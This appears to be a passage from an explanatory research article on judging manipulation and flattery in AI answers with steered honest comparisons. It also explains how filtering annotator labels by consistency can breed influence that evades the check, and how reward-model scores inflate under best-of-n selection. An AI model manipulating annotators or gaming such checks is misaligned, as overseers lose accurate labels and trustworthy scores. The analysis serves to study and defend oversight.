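The judges had to give higher manipulation scores to answers written under manipulative instructions than to answers written without them. On the same AUC measure, averaged over nine kinds of manipulation, GPT-4.1 improved from 0.89 to 0.95 and Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) from 0.86 to 0.93. Nearly all the improvement came from pairs that the judge had previously ranked wrongly. Some of those would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

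The comparison could also make judges worse. GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge, fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on manipulation. On a simpler task, spotting flattery in feedback on poems, nano improved but the full GPT-4.1 fell from 0.96 to 0.91, because it already caught nearly all the flattery. Scores also depended on the quality of the alternative. On the pooled manipulation examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.85 without an alternative, 0.91 with a steered one, 0.88 with one from a model simply asked to be honest, and 0.78 with an ordinary second attempt.

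Nobody has shown whether this would help human annotators. It might help Karl if the honest version of the direct answer left out the invented study, since he could then see how weak the advice looked. An honest alternative could also add a kind of answer missing from a skewed set. But steering requires access to the model's internals, and an alternative from the same model may repeat its errors. The researchers also dropped four of their 13 original categories of manipulation, partly because the model's ordinary answers were sometimes already manipulative.

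### When passing becomes the goal

A framing check might make some kinds of influence more common among the influenced labels that remain. Suppose a dataset contains 100 influenced labels. Half change 60 per cent of the time when the question is asked again, and the other half change 10 per cent of the time. If the developer deletes every label that changes, 20 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain. The steadier kind now makes up 69 per cent of the influenced labels, up from 50 per cent.

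If the developer trains a model on what is left, and that model influences the next set of annotators in the same proportions, a second round of deletion raises the figure to 84 per cent. This happens because the developer repeatedly removes the influence that the check can detect and trains on the influence it can't, so the model doesn't need to know about the check or plan to evade it. Rewarding a model directly for answers that people judge consistently could have the same effect more quickly.

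Wu's reward models show how a score can mislead a developer who uses it to select answers. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. The more answers a model had to choose from, the higher it scored its pick, even when Wu had swapped half of its training labels. But a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks of the model with half its labels swapped no higher than randomly chosen answers.

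A developer can reduce this risk by using the check only for audits and keeping its results out of training. Changing the wordings between audits also helps, as does tracking errors on verified answers alongside flip rates. If flip rates fall over several generations of models while errors on verified answers stay the same or rise, the annotators have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.
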